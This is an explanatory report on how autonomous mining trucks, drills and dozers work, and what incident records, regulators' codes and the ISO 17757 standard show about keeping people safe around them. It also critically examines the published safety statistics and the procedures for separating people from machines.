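# What autonomous mining and construction machinery reveals about behaving safely around unpredictable humans

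## The machines, the sites and the rules people are asked to follow

Autonomous mining machinery is heavy mobile equipment that drives and works with nobody at the controls for all or part of its cycle. The best-known example is the haul truck, a very large off-road truck that carries ore or waste rock. One current model, the Komatsu 930E-5AT, carries 290 tonnes (Pitts, 2026). *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) dates the start of development to the mid-1990s and the first commercial fleets, at mines in Chile and Australia, to 2008. Drills and bulldozers followed. An Australian mine drilled a whole production bench without an operator in 2014. At a few sites, one person now supervises several bulldozers from a workstation, making the first push by remote control and then leaving the machine to repeat it.

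Underground mines usually clear everyone out of the area where an autonomous loader runs. On the surface, autonomous trucks share roads with people in other vehicles and sometimes with people on foot. Safety there depends partly on the machines' equipment and partly on everyone following the site rules. Some people forget or ignore the rules, or misread the situation, so designers have to keep a loaded truck from hurting someone who is not where they should be.

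### How many trucks, and where

The industry has changed in size and location since most of the safety research appeared. The 2022 count below comes from a consultancy that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite. The later counts all come from the data company GlobalData. S&P Global (2023) and the trade outlet Mining Technology quoted its earlier figures, and *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (GlobalData, 2026) has the newest.

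| Date | Worldwide | Australia | China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | 706 | not given | Haight and Burgess-Limerick |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | 975 | not given | S&P Global |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 | Mining Technology |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 | Mining Technology |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | not given | 3,843 | GlobalData |

Nearly all of the growth over the last year was in China. Outside China, the count rose by 99 trucks, from 1,742 to 1,841. Forecasters did not expect this growth. In 2025, Mining Technology still predicted close to 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030.

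These figures are less reliable than they appear. GlobalData includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, and the dip in the Australian column probably reflects a recount. For China, the mobile-robot industry site CNMRA reports about 4,100 deliveries to open-pit mines, including test vehicles. The Express Tribune's *China launches 100 AI-powered mining trucks in global first for automation* reports a China National Coal Association projection that more than 5,000 trucks would be in use by the end of 2025. GlobalData's count was still below that level seven months later. Driverless machines make up only 4.2% of all mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, according to an estimate in Mining Technology.

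The move to China may make the available evidence less representative. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for incident descriptions but could get detailed ones only from Australian authorities. Australia had about a quarter of the trucks in July 2025 and presumably has a smaller share now. Chinese sites may also differ from earlier ones. Most early adopters kept driverless trucks apart from driven ones, but CNMRA describes a Chinese operation where 56 autonomous trucks run among roughly 500 manned vehicles.

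### One truck, one load

A trip starts in a control room, at the mine or in a distant operations centre. One controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick said each controller usually handles 25 trucks, with one "builder", a colleague who prepares the virtual roads and work areas. The truck receives an assignment through the supervisor system, the central command software. The assignment might be to go to a particular excavator and then to a particular crusher, and a task planner breaks it into steps. The on-board computer works out the truck's position and heading from satellite signals and inertial sensors and places them on a digital terrain map of the site. A navigation system then steers the truck along a lane that may exist only in the software.

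As the truck travels, the control system assigns it one stretch of route after another. The stretch it currently holds is called its permission line, and drivers of suitably equipped manned vehicles can see it on a screen in their cabs.

The truck gets information about those other vehicles from a radio network and from its own lidar and other sensors. Manned vehicles carry a site awareness system that shares everyone's position over the network, and the control software draws a virtual buffer around each of them, called the avoidance boundary, which autonomous machines must not enter. The truck's sensors detect objects ahead. A pickup without site awareness equipment shows up only on these sensors, which are crude. At BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, the technology could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider or an unequipped vehicle, according to a study by Pascoe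 and colleagues that Haight and Burgess-Limerick draw on.

When the network dropped out at Jimblebar, the trucks stopped at once and often ended up outside their lanes. The sensors also did not detect wet roads, so somebody had to notice the rain and enter a lower speed for that stretch. A human driver would have slowed down and warned the others by radio.

At the loading face, a person still operates the excavator, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick foresee no automated replacement in the near future. The truck drives a loop that brings it under the bucket. The lanes are temporary, and the software can switch them from one side of the excavator to the other. A dozer driver clearing spilled rock without watching the screen may not notice that a lane now runs through the spot where the dozer is working.

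Once loaded, the truck drives to a crusher or a waste dump, tips its load and gets its next assignment. An interlock should prevent it from tipping into a closed crusher, although Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a software error that let a controller bypass one. No one person ever has all the information, because the controller cannot feel the state of the road and the people in the pit do not have the controller's view of the fleet.

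### The people who remain, and what the site asks of them

Automation removes the driver from the haul truck, but the site still has service crews, people travelling in light vehicles such as pickups, and operators of graders, dozers, excavators and the water carts that wet the roads. Maintenance staff work on foot, as do the people who refuel the trucks, which drivers used to do themselves. When a truck loses contact with the network, someone has to climb aboard and drive it manually.

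Each mine writes its own rules for these people. Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice under the state's mine safety law, tells mines to set "interaction rules" and control access. It also tells them to train everyone on site and to consider separate roads for light vehicles. Most of this is recommendation ("should") and the detail is up to the mine. The incident reports and site accounts that Haight and Burgess-Limerick collected give a fair idea of what the detail looks like:

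- Give way to an autonomous truck at an intersection. After a near miss, stop, make a mayday call and tell the supervisor.
- Before working in an active loading area, lock it in the control system, so that trucks cannot drive in.
- Check the in-cab screen for permission lines.
- Take a vehicle without site awareness equipment into the autonomous operating zone (the marked area in which the site authorises machines to run in autonomous mode) only with an equipped escort.
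- On foot, check a truck's mode before boarding it, and stay off unless somebody has suspended it.

All of these rules require a busy person to remember something or read a display correctly. Teaching them is also a large job. At a new Australian coal mine where autonomous and manually driven trucks share the main haul roads, staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the volume of training had been their greatest challenge.

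### Slips, mistaken beliefs and violations

People who break a site rule can have very different things in mind.

In a slip, the person means to follow the rule but fails to do so. At Jimblebar, light-vehicle drivers sometimes forgot to lock an active mining area, or did not press the button properly, and driverless trucks drove in.

A person with a mistaken belief does what they intended but misunderstands the situation. One night in June 2019, a water-cart driver in Western Australia came to an intersection where a light tower shone into the windscreen. The driver checked the map display for autonomous trucks, as a careful person would, but misread the position of one and drove into its path. The cart stopped three metres from the truck.

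A deliberate violation is harder to document, because it depends on what the driver knew. The best candidate is an incident from January 2018, in which a light vehicle failed to give way to an autonomous truck that had begun a right turn from the opposite direction. The truck braked to a stop, and the light vehicle carried on through the intersection, passing less than ten metres from it. The driver made no mayday call and no report. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, class the case as over-trust, or relying on a machine's protection more than its real performance justifies. They think the driver probably counted on the truck to stop, since a haul truck is hard to overlook at that distance. They may well be right, but a driver who hadn't noticed the truck would also have driven on and reported nothing, and the regulator's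 summary contains no account from the driver. The event came to light through replays from the truck, and other crossings of this kind could easily be missing from the incident reports.

Some cases fit none of these descriptions. In August 2014 a truck at Jimblebar turned across the path of a water cart and the two collided. The site had released a new turning loop in the control system without marking the intersection on the ground or telling people what it was for. The cart's driver had a screen but was not fully aware of the truck's intended path. It would be odd to call the driver a rule-breaker, because the site had already skipped a step of its own.

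The truck detects much the same thing in all of these cases, a vehicle in its way, but the differences between them matter for preventing the next one. A clearer map display might have helped the water-cart driver in 2019, but it would not stop a driver who has seen the truck and is counting on it to brake.

### What ISO 17757 covers

The international safety standard for these machines is ISO 17757, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) replaced the first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), and remains current after ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. The standard has much in common with the Western Australian code, partly because the working group behind the code held a joint workshop with the ISO committee in September 2014, and ISO credits the group with input.

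ISO's 2019 text has seventeen clauses. Clause 4 sets general requirements for the machine, such as those for stop systems, mode lights, braking and steering. Clauses 5 to 11 each cover one part of the system: positioning, digital terrain map, perception, navigation, task planner, communications and supervisor system. Clause 12 covers access to the autonomous operating zone, 13 and 14 site procedures and operational hazards, 15 and 16 verification and conformity, and 17 labels and manuals. The nine annexes include a list of significant hazards and guidance on access control and supervision. All nine are "informative", ISO's term for non-binding.

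In 2017 ISO limited the document to additional hazards of autonomous machine systems "when used as intended", and the 2019 edition keeps those words. That scope is awkward for a report about people who break rules. ISO's *Continuous surface miners (CSM)* (2017), which covers another kind of mining machine, and ISO (2024), which covers autonomous farm machinery, include both intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

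Yet clause 4.1 of ISO 17757 requires the responsible parties to assess risks using the principles of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, and to reduce every risk they identify to an acceptable level. The assessment includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, a concept already present in the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, which ISO 17757 cites. The draft revision of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines such misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include lapses of concentration, carelessness, pressure to keep the machine running and taking the "path of least resistance".

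The two passages can be more or less reconciled. Most likely, the scope sentence identifies the hazards for which ISO 17757 supplies ready-made requirements, and the risk assessment must cover the rest. On that reading, foreseeable rule-breaking counts, but each manufacturer and each mine must decide for itself which behaviour to expect and how much protection is enough. The second edition changes little here. In the French text, ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), clause 4.1 adds that the system must meet requirements on electromagnetic compatibility (electrical interference), and that designers must also apply ISO 12100 to hazards that are relevant but not "significant" and that the standard leaves out. ISO 12100 defines a significant hazard as one that calls for specific action. A pickup in front of a moving haul truck surely does, so neither addition addresses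 it. ISO's list of main changes in 2019 covers electromagnetic compatibility, brake and steering tests, radio equipment, cybersecurity and a sample conformity form, but not misuse.

"Misuse" may be the wrong word for what a driver does by cutting in front of a haul truck, because that driver is not using the truck. The ISO 12100 draft still covers the driver, because designers must consider other people whose exposure to the hazard they can reasonably foresee, from operators of adjacent machinery to visitors who know nothing of the site rules. "Misuse" better describes what a driver does by forgetting to lock a loading area. ISO 17757 defines the autonomous machine system to include the supporting systems and infrastructure, and the lock is plausibly part of that, so this driver is using the system wrongly.

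There is little doubt that such behaviour is foreseeable, at least in Western Australia. In a 2015 code, the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum listed unauthorised entry, inadvertent access, overriding an alarm and encounters with pedestrians among the risks a mine should consider. Courts there may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard.

The ISO 12100 draft also limits how far designers can rely on rules for protection. They must allow for training and organisational measures being less reliable than proven technical ones, and may not use training as a substitute for safer design or safeguards where those are practicable. They must also consider what tempts people to get round a safeguard, for instance that it slows production or is hard to use. A duty to give way at an intersection is an organisational measure, and a driver in a hurry may be tempted to ignore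 it because it slows them down.

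## What the incident records show

Western Australia has the most detailed public record of what goes wrong around autonomous mining machines. The state's mine safety regulator publishes short summaries of reported incidents online so that the industry can learn from them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 that involved automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs.

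The most common truck incident was an encroachment, in which a manned vehicle enters an autonomous truck's permission line and the truck brakes. The vehicles collided in seven of the eighteen encroachments. Ten trucks lost traction on roads wet from rain or from a water cart. Ten more incidents began when a mechanical or electrical part failed, which might send a truck into the bank of earth beside the road or set off emergency braking. The other fifteen were varied and included a lightning strike that burst a tyre and three incidents in which somebody was driving the truck manually.

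Two of the traction losses ended with one autonomous truck hitting another. Haight and Burgess-Limerick see no risk to people in either collision, but note that the same slide could have been much more serious near an occupied light vehicle.

Six of the eight drill incidents happened while the rig was travelling. Two rigs ran into a bank or a trough, three hit or nearly hit another rig, and one hit a parked light vehicle. Drill rigs move slowly, so severe harm is unlikely. Still, their obstacle detection should have prevented contact, and the summaries typically contain no explanation of why it didn't.

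These counts can't be converted into rates, because the number of autonomous trucks grew over the period and the review has no figures for hours worked or for how often trucks and manned vehicles met. The database also contains only what mines reported to the regulator, so seven collisions in eighteen encroachments doesn't mean that braking fails 39% of the time. BHP's Jimblebar mine kept its own, broader records, which over five financial years included 135 incidents in which the system detected a possible collision between a driverless truck and another machine. The regulator's database has eighteen encroachments for the whole state in more than eleven years. The two categories don't match exactly, but mines probably never reported most of the occasions on which a truck stopped in good time.

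### What the summaries leave out

An incident summary is usually a few sentences long. It includes the date, the types of vehicle, the order of events and often how far apart the vehicles stopped. Many summaries end with the opening of an investigation and don't include its result.

The most important detail missing from the records, for the question of rule-breaking, is what the driver intended. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote summaries of six of the eighteen encroachments, and four of these include something about what the driver was looking at or thinking. In March 2016, a water-cart driver saw an approaching truck on the screen, judged that there was room to turn, and collided with it. The summary has too little detail to tell whether this was an honest misjudgement or a knowing gamble. The reviewers think only one of the six encroachments was probably deliberate, the one in January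 2018 in which the light vehicle drove on through the intersection.

So nobody can tell from this database which of the eighteen cases were slips, mistaken beliefs or violations, or whether better displays or stricter discipline would prevent more of them.

The category also tends to imply that the manned vehicle was at fault. The 2014 collision at Jimblebar counts as an encroachment, although the truck turned across the water cart's path. The short summary of that collision omits the unmarked intersection, which is described in the regulator's longer account, WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. In a near miss in December 2019, two trucks drove forward as people were trying to board them. The summary mentions lost communications, while WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* traces the loss to a failed communications trailer and adds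 that the people there had instructions to deactivate vehicles. In both cases the longer report identified causes that the site could have controlled. Many of the other encroachments may have such causes too, but their short summaries would not reveal them.

### The falling rate at Jimblebar

The best-known figure for the benefit of automation comes from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz's *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, published in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal* in 2022. They analysed 998 haul truck incidents from the 2014 to 2018 financial years at one Western Australian mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. Over that period, the mine switched from trucks with drivers to driverless trucks. Per million hours driven, it had 589 incidents in the first year, then 858, 724, 540 and finally 51. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeat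 the resulting claim that the incident rate fell by more than 90%.

The yearly values in this series conflict with the same article's averages for the whole period, which are 968 incidents per million hours for manually driven trucks, 866 for driverless ones and 921 for both together. An overall average cannot be higher than every yearly value that makes it up, and the highest yearly value is 858.

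The number of hours makes the mismatch clearer. The manual trucks had 566 incidents at a rate of 968 per million hours, which implies about 585,000 hours of driving. The driverless trucks had 432 incidents at 866 per million hours, which implies about 499,000 hours. The total, 1.08 million hours, is consistent with the article's statement that the trucks drove for over a million. But a graph in the article appears to show 121 driverless incidents in the final year. At 51 per million hours, 121 incidents would take about 2.4 million hours, more than twice the total for both kinds of truck over all five years.

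The yearly series may use a different count of hours, or it may contain a mistake. The article doesn't explain the conflict, and the later reviews repeat the fall without mentioning the problem. According to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, the site began to use autonomous vehicles exclusively in November 2017, so driverless trucks did most of the work in the final year. That makes the figure of 51 for that year hard to reconcile with a driverless average of 866 over the whole period. Until the conflict is resolved, 968 against 866 is the better comparison because those figures agree with the incident counts. They put driverless trucks about 11% lower.

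Even that comparison mixes very different events. The counts in the table below come from Pascoe and colleagues, and the rates use the hours above. The rows overlap because the article sorts the same incidents both by type and by hazard.

| Incidents | Manual trucks | Per million hours | Driverless trucks | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
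| Contact between the truck and another machine | 135 | 231 | 32 | 64 |
| Truck slid or left its lane | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| Hazard: light vehicle | 15 | 26 | 5 | 10 |
| Hazard: clean-up machine near the excavator | 3 | 5 | 66 | 132 |
| Hazard: road maintenance machine | 5 | 9 | 22 | 44 |

Injuries fell sharply because the trucks no longer carry drivers. Drivers had hurt their backs, necks and shoulders when an excavator dropped heavy loads into the tray, or when they drove for hours on rough roads. This is probably the clearest safety benefit in the record, but it does not show how the trucks behave around people outside them.

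The results are mixed for people outside the trucks. Incidents with light vehicles fell by more than half, though from small numbers, while incidents with the dozers and other machines that clean up around the excavator rose about 26-fold. Much of that rise may come from differences in recording. When a driverless truck detects a possible collision, the event can end up in the incident system, but nobody records a human driver slowing down to let a dozer finish. The same applies to the 190 lane breaches, since nobody writes a report each time a driver drifts wide on a bend. Part of the 26-fold rise may still be real, because the control system can generate a new lane where a dozer is working, but the counts can't be used to work out how much.

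Pascoe and colleagues also found that staff had filed a significant portion of the mine's driverless truck incidents as "financial". They noticed this when a search for health and safety incidents missed some truck incidents that they knew had happened. With no driver to hurt, a truck that slides out of its lane looks like lost production. This matters for every company figure, because a count of only the incidents labelled "safety" will miss more of the driverless incidents than of those with drivers. The researchers widened their search and read through 1,223 incidents to decide which involved trucks. They add that they studied a single mine, that some incidents may have gone unreported, and that another reader might have sorted the descriptions differently.

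### The comparisons from BHP and Rio Tinto

BHP told investors in October 2022 that autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its non-autonomous mines. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* presents this as the reason for a faster roll-out of automation across nearly the whole heavy vehicle fleet.

The statement, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote it, doesn't give the number of collisions or hours, or define a collision. It could refer to a rate or a plain count. If BHP's analysts counted only incidents labelled "safety", the habit of labelling driverless incidents "financial" would make Jimblebar look safer than it was. Jimblebar also differs from BHP's other mines in more than its trucks. It has operated only since 2013, and a newer mine may well have a different layout and roads.

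The same presentation also showed a 65% fall in events with fatal potential across BHP's Western Australian iron ore division between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. BHP attributed the fall partly to automation and also to an anti-collision programme for surface vehicles that ran in the same years, and the published figure does not separate the two effects. This overlap is less of a problem for the 75% figure, which compares mines with one another, as long as the programme reached all of them equally.

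The mining company Rio Tinto told an industry forum on collision avoidance in 2023 that its autonomous sites had about 0.27 collision near misses involving trucks per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at sites with drivers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so the comparison is partly between countries, and the sites may differ in other systematic ways.

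Rio Tinto's definition of a near miss is also unclear. Jimblebar recorded 135 possible collisions in about half a million driverless hours, or roughly 270 per million hours, which is a thousand times Rio Tinto's figure. The two companies run similar machines in the same region, so the gap is almost certainly because Rio Tinto reserves the term "near miss" for something much rarer.

Near misses with automated trucks are so rare that a couple of unreported cases would noticeably change the rate. Pascoe and colleagues put the number of automated haul trucks in the Pilbara, Western Australia's main iron ore region, at more than 350 in about 2019. If 350 trucks each ran for 6,000 hours a year, at Rio Tinto's rate they would have about one near miss every two years between them. But mines probably overlook even more near misses at sites with drivers, because the January 2018 crossing was discovered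 through the truck's replays, which a manually driven truck may not have. If so, the true gap is wider than the published one.

Reporting rules also change. The *Quarterly safety report* (2026) from the NSW Resources Regulator, which regulates mines in New South Wales, warns that its data change with reporting requirements and that staff sometimes find and reclassify older incidents. Neither company's figure comes with an assurance that every site used the same threshold for recording incidents in every year.

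The most serious limitation of these rates is that they are all per hour of truck operation. Automation takes most of the drivers off the haul roads, so an autonomous truck meets fewer people in an average hour. At Jimblebar, manual trucks failed to give way to each other 74 times. Between driverless trucks the number fell to zero, because their permission lines keep them apart. That is a real gain, and it comes from removing human decisions from most encounters. The risk in each encounter that still involves a human driver could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. Working that out would require the number of encounters, which neither BHP nor Rio Tinto has published with these figures.

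Together, the comparisons make it likely that autonomous sites have fewer truck collisions. It would take a lot of bias to produce a tenfold gap if there were no real difference, and separate records from Jimblebar show that contact between trucks and other machines fell by about 70% per hour driven. It is still unknown how much of this improvement extends to a person who breaks a rule in front of a truck.

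### The American search that found nothing

Haight and Burgess-Limerick also looked for cases in the United States, using 91,957 records of injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 obtained from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator. A word search narrowed these to 2,018 cases involving machine use, of which 76 appeared to involve automation and six mentioned robots. On closer reading, some of the 76 had nothing to do with automation, and none involved automated mining equipment.

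Most of the incidents involved much simpler devices, such as palletizers, conveyors and automatic doors. Somebody bumped a controller and switched it from manual to automatic, or changed the mode without knowing which mode it was in. One worker released the control box for a set of ventilation doors, and it swung back and hit a colleague on the cheek. Some of the accidents broke arms and legs.

The most likely reason for the empty result is that American mines had few autonomous machines. *A Global Perspective on Automation Experience in Mining* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2024) describes US mining as behind other advanced countries in adopting automated systems. With so few machines, an investigator would expect to find few or no incidents even if each machine were fairly dangerous.

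The word search could also have missed cases, because it finds an autonomous truck only if whoever filled in the report mentioned that the truck was autonomous. And if American mines report as selectively as Western Australian ones seem to, they would rarely report a truck that braked in time to avoid a pickup.

The search is modest evidence that people get hurt when they are wrong about which mode a machine is in. The people who tried to board the two trucks in Western Australia in 2019 made the same kind of mistake with far larger machines. The search is not evidence that autonomous mining machines are safe.

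### Was the truck driving itself?

A count of autonomous truck incidents based on news reports can easily include some that happened while a person was driving. The term "autonomous truck" refers to the truck's equipment, and people still drive these trucks manually for recovery, calibration and maintenance.

Accounts of an incident at Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine conflict. The website Failure First dates it to November 2019 and describes it as a perception failure, in which an autonomous truck with sensor blind spots did not identify a light vehicle in its path and the occupants survived. AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*, published at the time, reports that an electrical maintainer was working on a stationary, loaded truck when it moved and crushed a light vehicle parked beside it. Rio Tinto said that it had retrofitted the truck with autonomous technology, but that the truck was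 in manual mode and outside the autonomous zone. Nobody was hurt. The light vehicle seems to have been empty, since a former mine worker told AMSJ that things could have been a lot worse if somebody had been waiting inside.

The statement about manual mode comes from the company, which had an obvious interest in making it, and the regulator was still making enquiries. But the other details fit, including AMSJ's note that nobody had chocked the wheels. A loaded truck without chocks can roll away whether a person or a computer is driving it. The accident doesn't support lessons about lidar or blind spots. AMSJ probably added to the confusion by writing in its first sentence that an autonomous haul truck ran over a light vehicle.

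Relevant incidents can also be wrongly left out. In 2019 an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one after a communications fault, and the company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed in any way. Haight and Burgess-Limerick were not persuaded. A collision can result from how a system works even when every component does what its designers intended, so a claim that the system did not fail is a poor reason to exclude a case.

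There is too little information to tell whether the truck that crashed in November 2024 at Ken's Bore, a Mineral Resources mine in the Pilbara, was driving itself. The company had announced a fleet of 120 autonomous road trains a year earlier, and the trade magazine Safe To Work filed its story about the crash under *Automation and robotics*. But the magazine's summary mentions only a truck crash and an investigation, and the same heading includes a story about work rosters for BHP's train drivers.

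### Deaths and injuries up to 2026

None of these records contains a death caused by a surface mining machine that was driving itself. For haul trucks with drivers, Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012.

Injuries are harder to rule out. Three technicians at Jimblebar were injured while attending to driverless trucks. One hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, and another reached into a spinning lidar unit that looked stationary. The third was injured during a truck test when the retarder, a device that slows the truck on descents, engaged suddenly. This third case comes closest to an injury caused by an autonomous truck's own action, but it is unclear from the article whether the software or a person applied the retarder.

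Some collisions have also happened with a person very close by. Mining Monthly reported that in May 2019 a semi-autonomous dozer at a coal mine in New South Wales pushed an excavator sideways and trapped its driver, whom rescuers freed uninjured. In August 2023 an autonomous truck at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland hit a manned excavator after a communications loss. According to Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, the excavator's operator had climbed out of the cab and was on the way back in when the connection returned. Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* describes damage to a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm.

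The Western Australian review does not cover the Goonyella collision, which happened outside the state and after the review's cut-off in May 2021. The number of autonomous trucks has grown several times over since that cut-off, but the public evidence from this period is mostly scattered news stories and official notices. The notices rarely separate autonomous machines from others, so each case needs checking.

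Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) describes the most recent death, which followed a collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle at the Peak Downs mine shortly before dawn on 24 July 2026. The passenger in the light vehicle died and its driver went to hospital. A person was driving the haul truck and was unhurt, but the site rules for autonomous trucks exist to prevent the same kind of encounter.

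The NSW Resources Regulator lists selected mining deaths in Australia and abroad for the last three months of 2025 and attributes none of them to a self-driving machine. One of the dead was an American haul truck driver whose truck went over the bank at the edge of the road and into a flooded pit, an accident that would have wrecked the truck but killed no one if it had been driverless.

One quarter of selected cases is a small sample, and a serious injury in China, where most autonomous trucks now run, could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

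## Keeping people and machines apart

The most reliable way to protect someone from a driverless truck is to keep them apart. If there is no pickup on the road, safety doesn't depend on the truck's sensors recognising one or on a pickup driver giving way. Under the 2015 code from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, mines should separate autonomous fleets from manned operations where possible.

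Separation still depends on people to draw the boundary, control the entrance and make sure the area is empty before the machines start. They can usually do this without a truck coming towards them, which is a large advantage. But a mistake at this stage can go unnoticed until a machine acts on it.

### Getting in and handing the area back

ISO defines the access control system of an autonomous operating zone as a physical barrier, or a virtual or electronic system, that monitors, authorises and controls the movement of people and equipment into and out of the zone. Clause 12 of ISO 17757 lists factors to consider, but each mine works out the details in its own risk assessment. Procedures therefore vary, but they seem to follow a common sequence, based on the codes and the accounts from mines.

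The driver first asks for permission to enter. At mines with autonomous trucks, the control room handles routine access requests, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. At a site with human drivers, a senior operator in the area may answer the radio instead. Western Australia's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety has a code of practice for all the state's mines, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), which makes supervisors responsible for ensuring that vehicles and pedestrians enter areas with active heavy machinery only with authorisation.

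A windrow, which is a long ridge of earth or rock, blocks vehicles at the entrance without checking them, while an electronic gate can compare a vehicle and its driver with a list. Either the gate or the person answering the radio must check that the driver is trained for the zone and that the vehicle has a working site awareness system, because the 2015 code includes untrained people and vehicles outside the system among the risks of an autonomous area.

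A vehicle without that system can go in with an escort that has it. The control system receives a position only from the escort, so the visitor's safety depends on staying close to the escort. Under the 2026 code, a mine should set requirements for the escort vehicle and its driver, and for how they communicate with other traffic. The mine can also define fixed routes for regular visitors such as freight deliveries. Subcontractors who bring vehicles must be given a hand-held radio and an escort to and from their place of work.

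Emergency crews are a special case because they are in a hurry and may never have worked near the trucks. Under the 2015 code, they should learn in advance which controls apply before they enter. A member of the autonomous mining team should brief them and may need to escort them to the scene.

Permission to enter the zone doesn't by itself keep trucks away from a particular spot. In a loading area, the lock keeps them away, and for maintenance work the 2015 code includes both physical and virtual demarcation. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety has a stricter rule for areas where several machines operate and the mine cannot separate vehicles by size. All mobile machinery there must stop before a support vehicle or pedestrian enters. The department uses "must" only for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations.

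Handing the area back to the machines needs the most care, because they may start moving as soon as the handover is done. Under the 2015 code, mines should have procedures for checking, clearing and acknowledging the change of mode. At a minimum, somebody has to confirm that everyone has left and that the digital map still matches the ground, and the controller has to acknowledge this before releasing the machines. The code lists a machine starting without the all-clear among the incidents that mines had to report.

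Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that British Columbia requires mines to have a procedure for clearing an autonomous area before a restart. ISO 17757 requires that an operator be able to engage autonomous mode from a safe position, and that no single human error can cause an unintended change of mode.

### Tunnels and open pits

An underground mine can separate people from machines almost completely. Tunnels have solid walls and few entrances, so a mine can clear people from a loader's zone and then guard the entrances. By 2006, De Beers was controlling access to the automated production area of its Finch diamond mine in South Africa. If a mine connects the barrier at an entrance to its stop system, a person who walks through it halts the loaders without any machine having to recognise them, and production waits until somebody has cleared the area.

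The Mandela Mining Precinct, a South African public-private partnership, also suggests tracking people underground in real time, so that the system flags anyone who enters a no-go zone.

More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries associated with them. They attribute this at least partly to isolating people from the machines. They are probably right, but a lack of reports is weaker evidence than a proper count of injuries, and automation also took the loaders' drivers out of danger.

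An open pit has no walls between trucks and people, and much of the work inside the zone needs people. The outer boundary can keep out anyone who doesn't need to be there. The people working inside depend on smaller, more temporary separations, such as a locked loading area or the virtual buffer around a vehicle, and somebody has to keep these up to date throughout the shift.

### How ordinary mistakes undo it

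The loading-area lock at Jimblebar didn't keep trucks out if a driver forgot to set it or didn't press the button properly, because the area stayed open until somebody locked it. If areas stayed locked until somebody opened them, the same mistakes would only delay a truck, though people could still open the wrong area. ISO's rule against letting a single human error change a machine's mode would also be a good rule for locks.

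In May 2018 a drill rig at another Western Australian site crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, according to the regulator's summary quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Staff had updated the rig's digital boundary so that it could move to another part of the drill pattern, but the boundary was wrong. The people working there saw the rig behind a manned drill and called the control room operator to stop it. It came to rest about 15 metres from the manned drill. The cones marked the edge of the area for people but had no effect on the rig, which followed its digital boundary.

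Drill rigs are slow, which gave the workers time to notice and call, but a haul truck at 40 km/h covers 15 metres in under 1.5 seconds. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety requires separation distances to exceed the measured stopping distance of the worst-braking vehicle on site, under the worst conditions of road, load and driver. In the department's example, a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 22.2 metres during a two-second delay before the brakes slow it, so a 50-metre gap leaves only 27.8 metres for braking. A generous gap makes a small error in the boundary less dangerous, but it doesn't protect people whose work area falls inside the boundary.

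The 2014 collision at Jimblebar involved the opposite mismatch, a turning loop that existed only in the control system. The 2015 code covers both problems, and its examples of risks include out-of-date survey plans and virtual intersections that nobody has built. British Columbia goes further and makes anyone who enters commands or information into an autonomous system responsible for doing so safely. The province's explanatory notes extend this responsibility to people who survey the working area or design the digital environment.

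Legal responsibility may make people more careful, but interruptions in the control room make careful work harder. Staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that routine access requests interrupted them while they were building virtual roads and work areas, which requires sustained concentration. The researchers also watched a controller become frustrated when a second radio call arrived before the first request was complete. Stricter entry control means more of these calls, so it could contribute to boundary errors, although the summary of the drill incident doesn't explain how the wrong boundary got into the system.

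Escorts can fail in simple ways. At Jimblebar, an escort vehicle broke down and left the vehicle it was escorting, which had no site awareness equipment, with fewer layers of protection. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also heard of a service vehicle without the equipment that travelled through an autonomous zone with no escort. A breakdown is easy to foresee, but the escorting advice in the 2026 code doesn't cover it. A sensible rule would be to stop nearby trucks until another escort arrives.

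In underground mines, operators have started automated equipment in an isolated area while people were still inside. These areas can contain several faces, the rock surfaces where mining takes place, and the people were at a different face from the equipment. The check that the whole area was empty had failed. The barrier may have worked perfectly, since it only detects someone crossing it.

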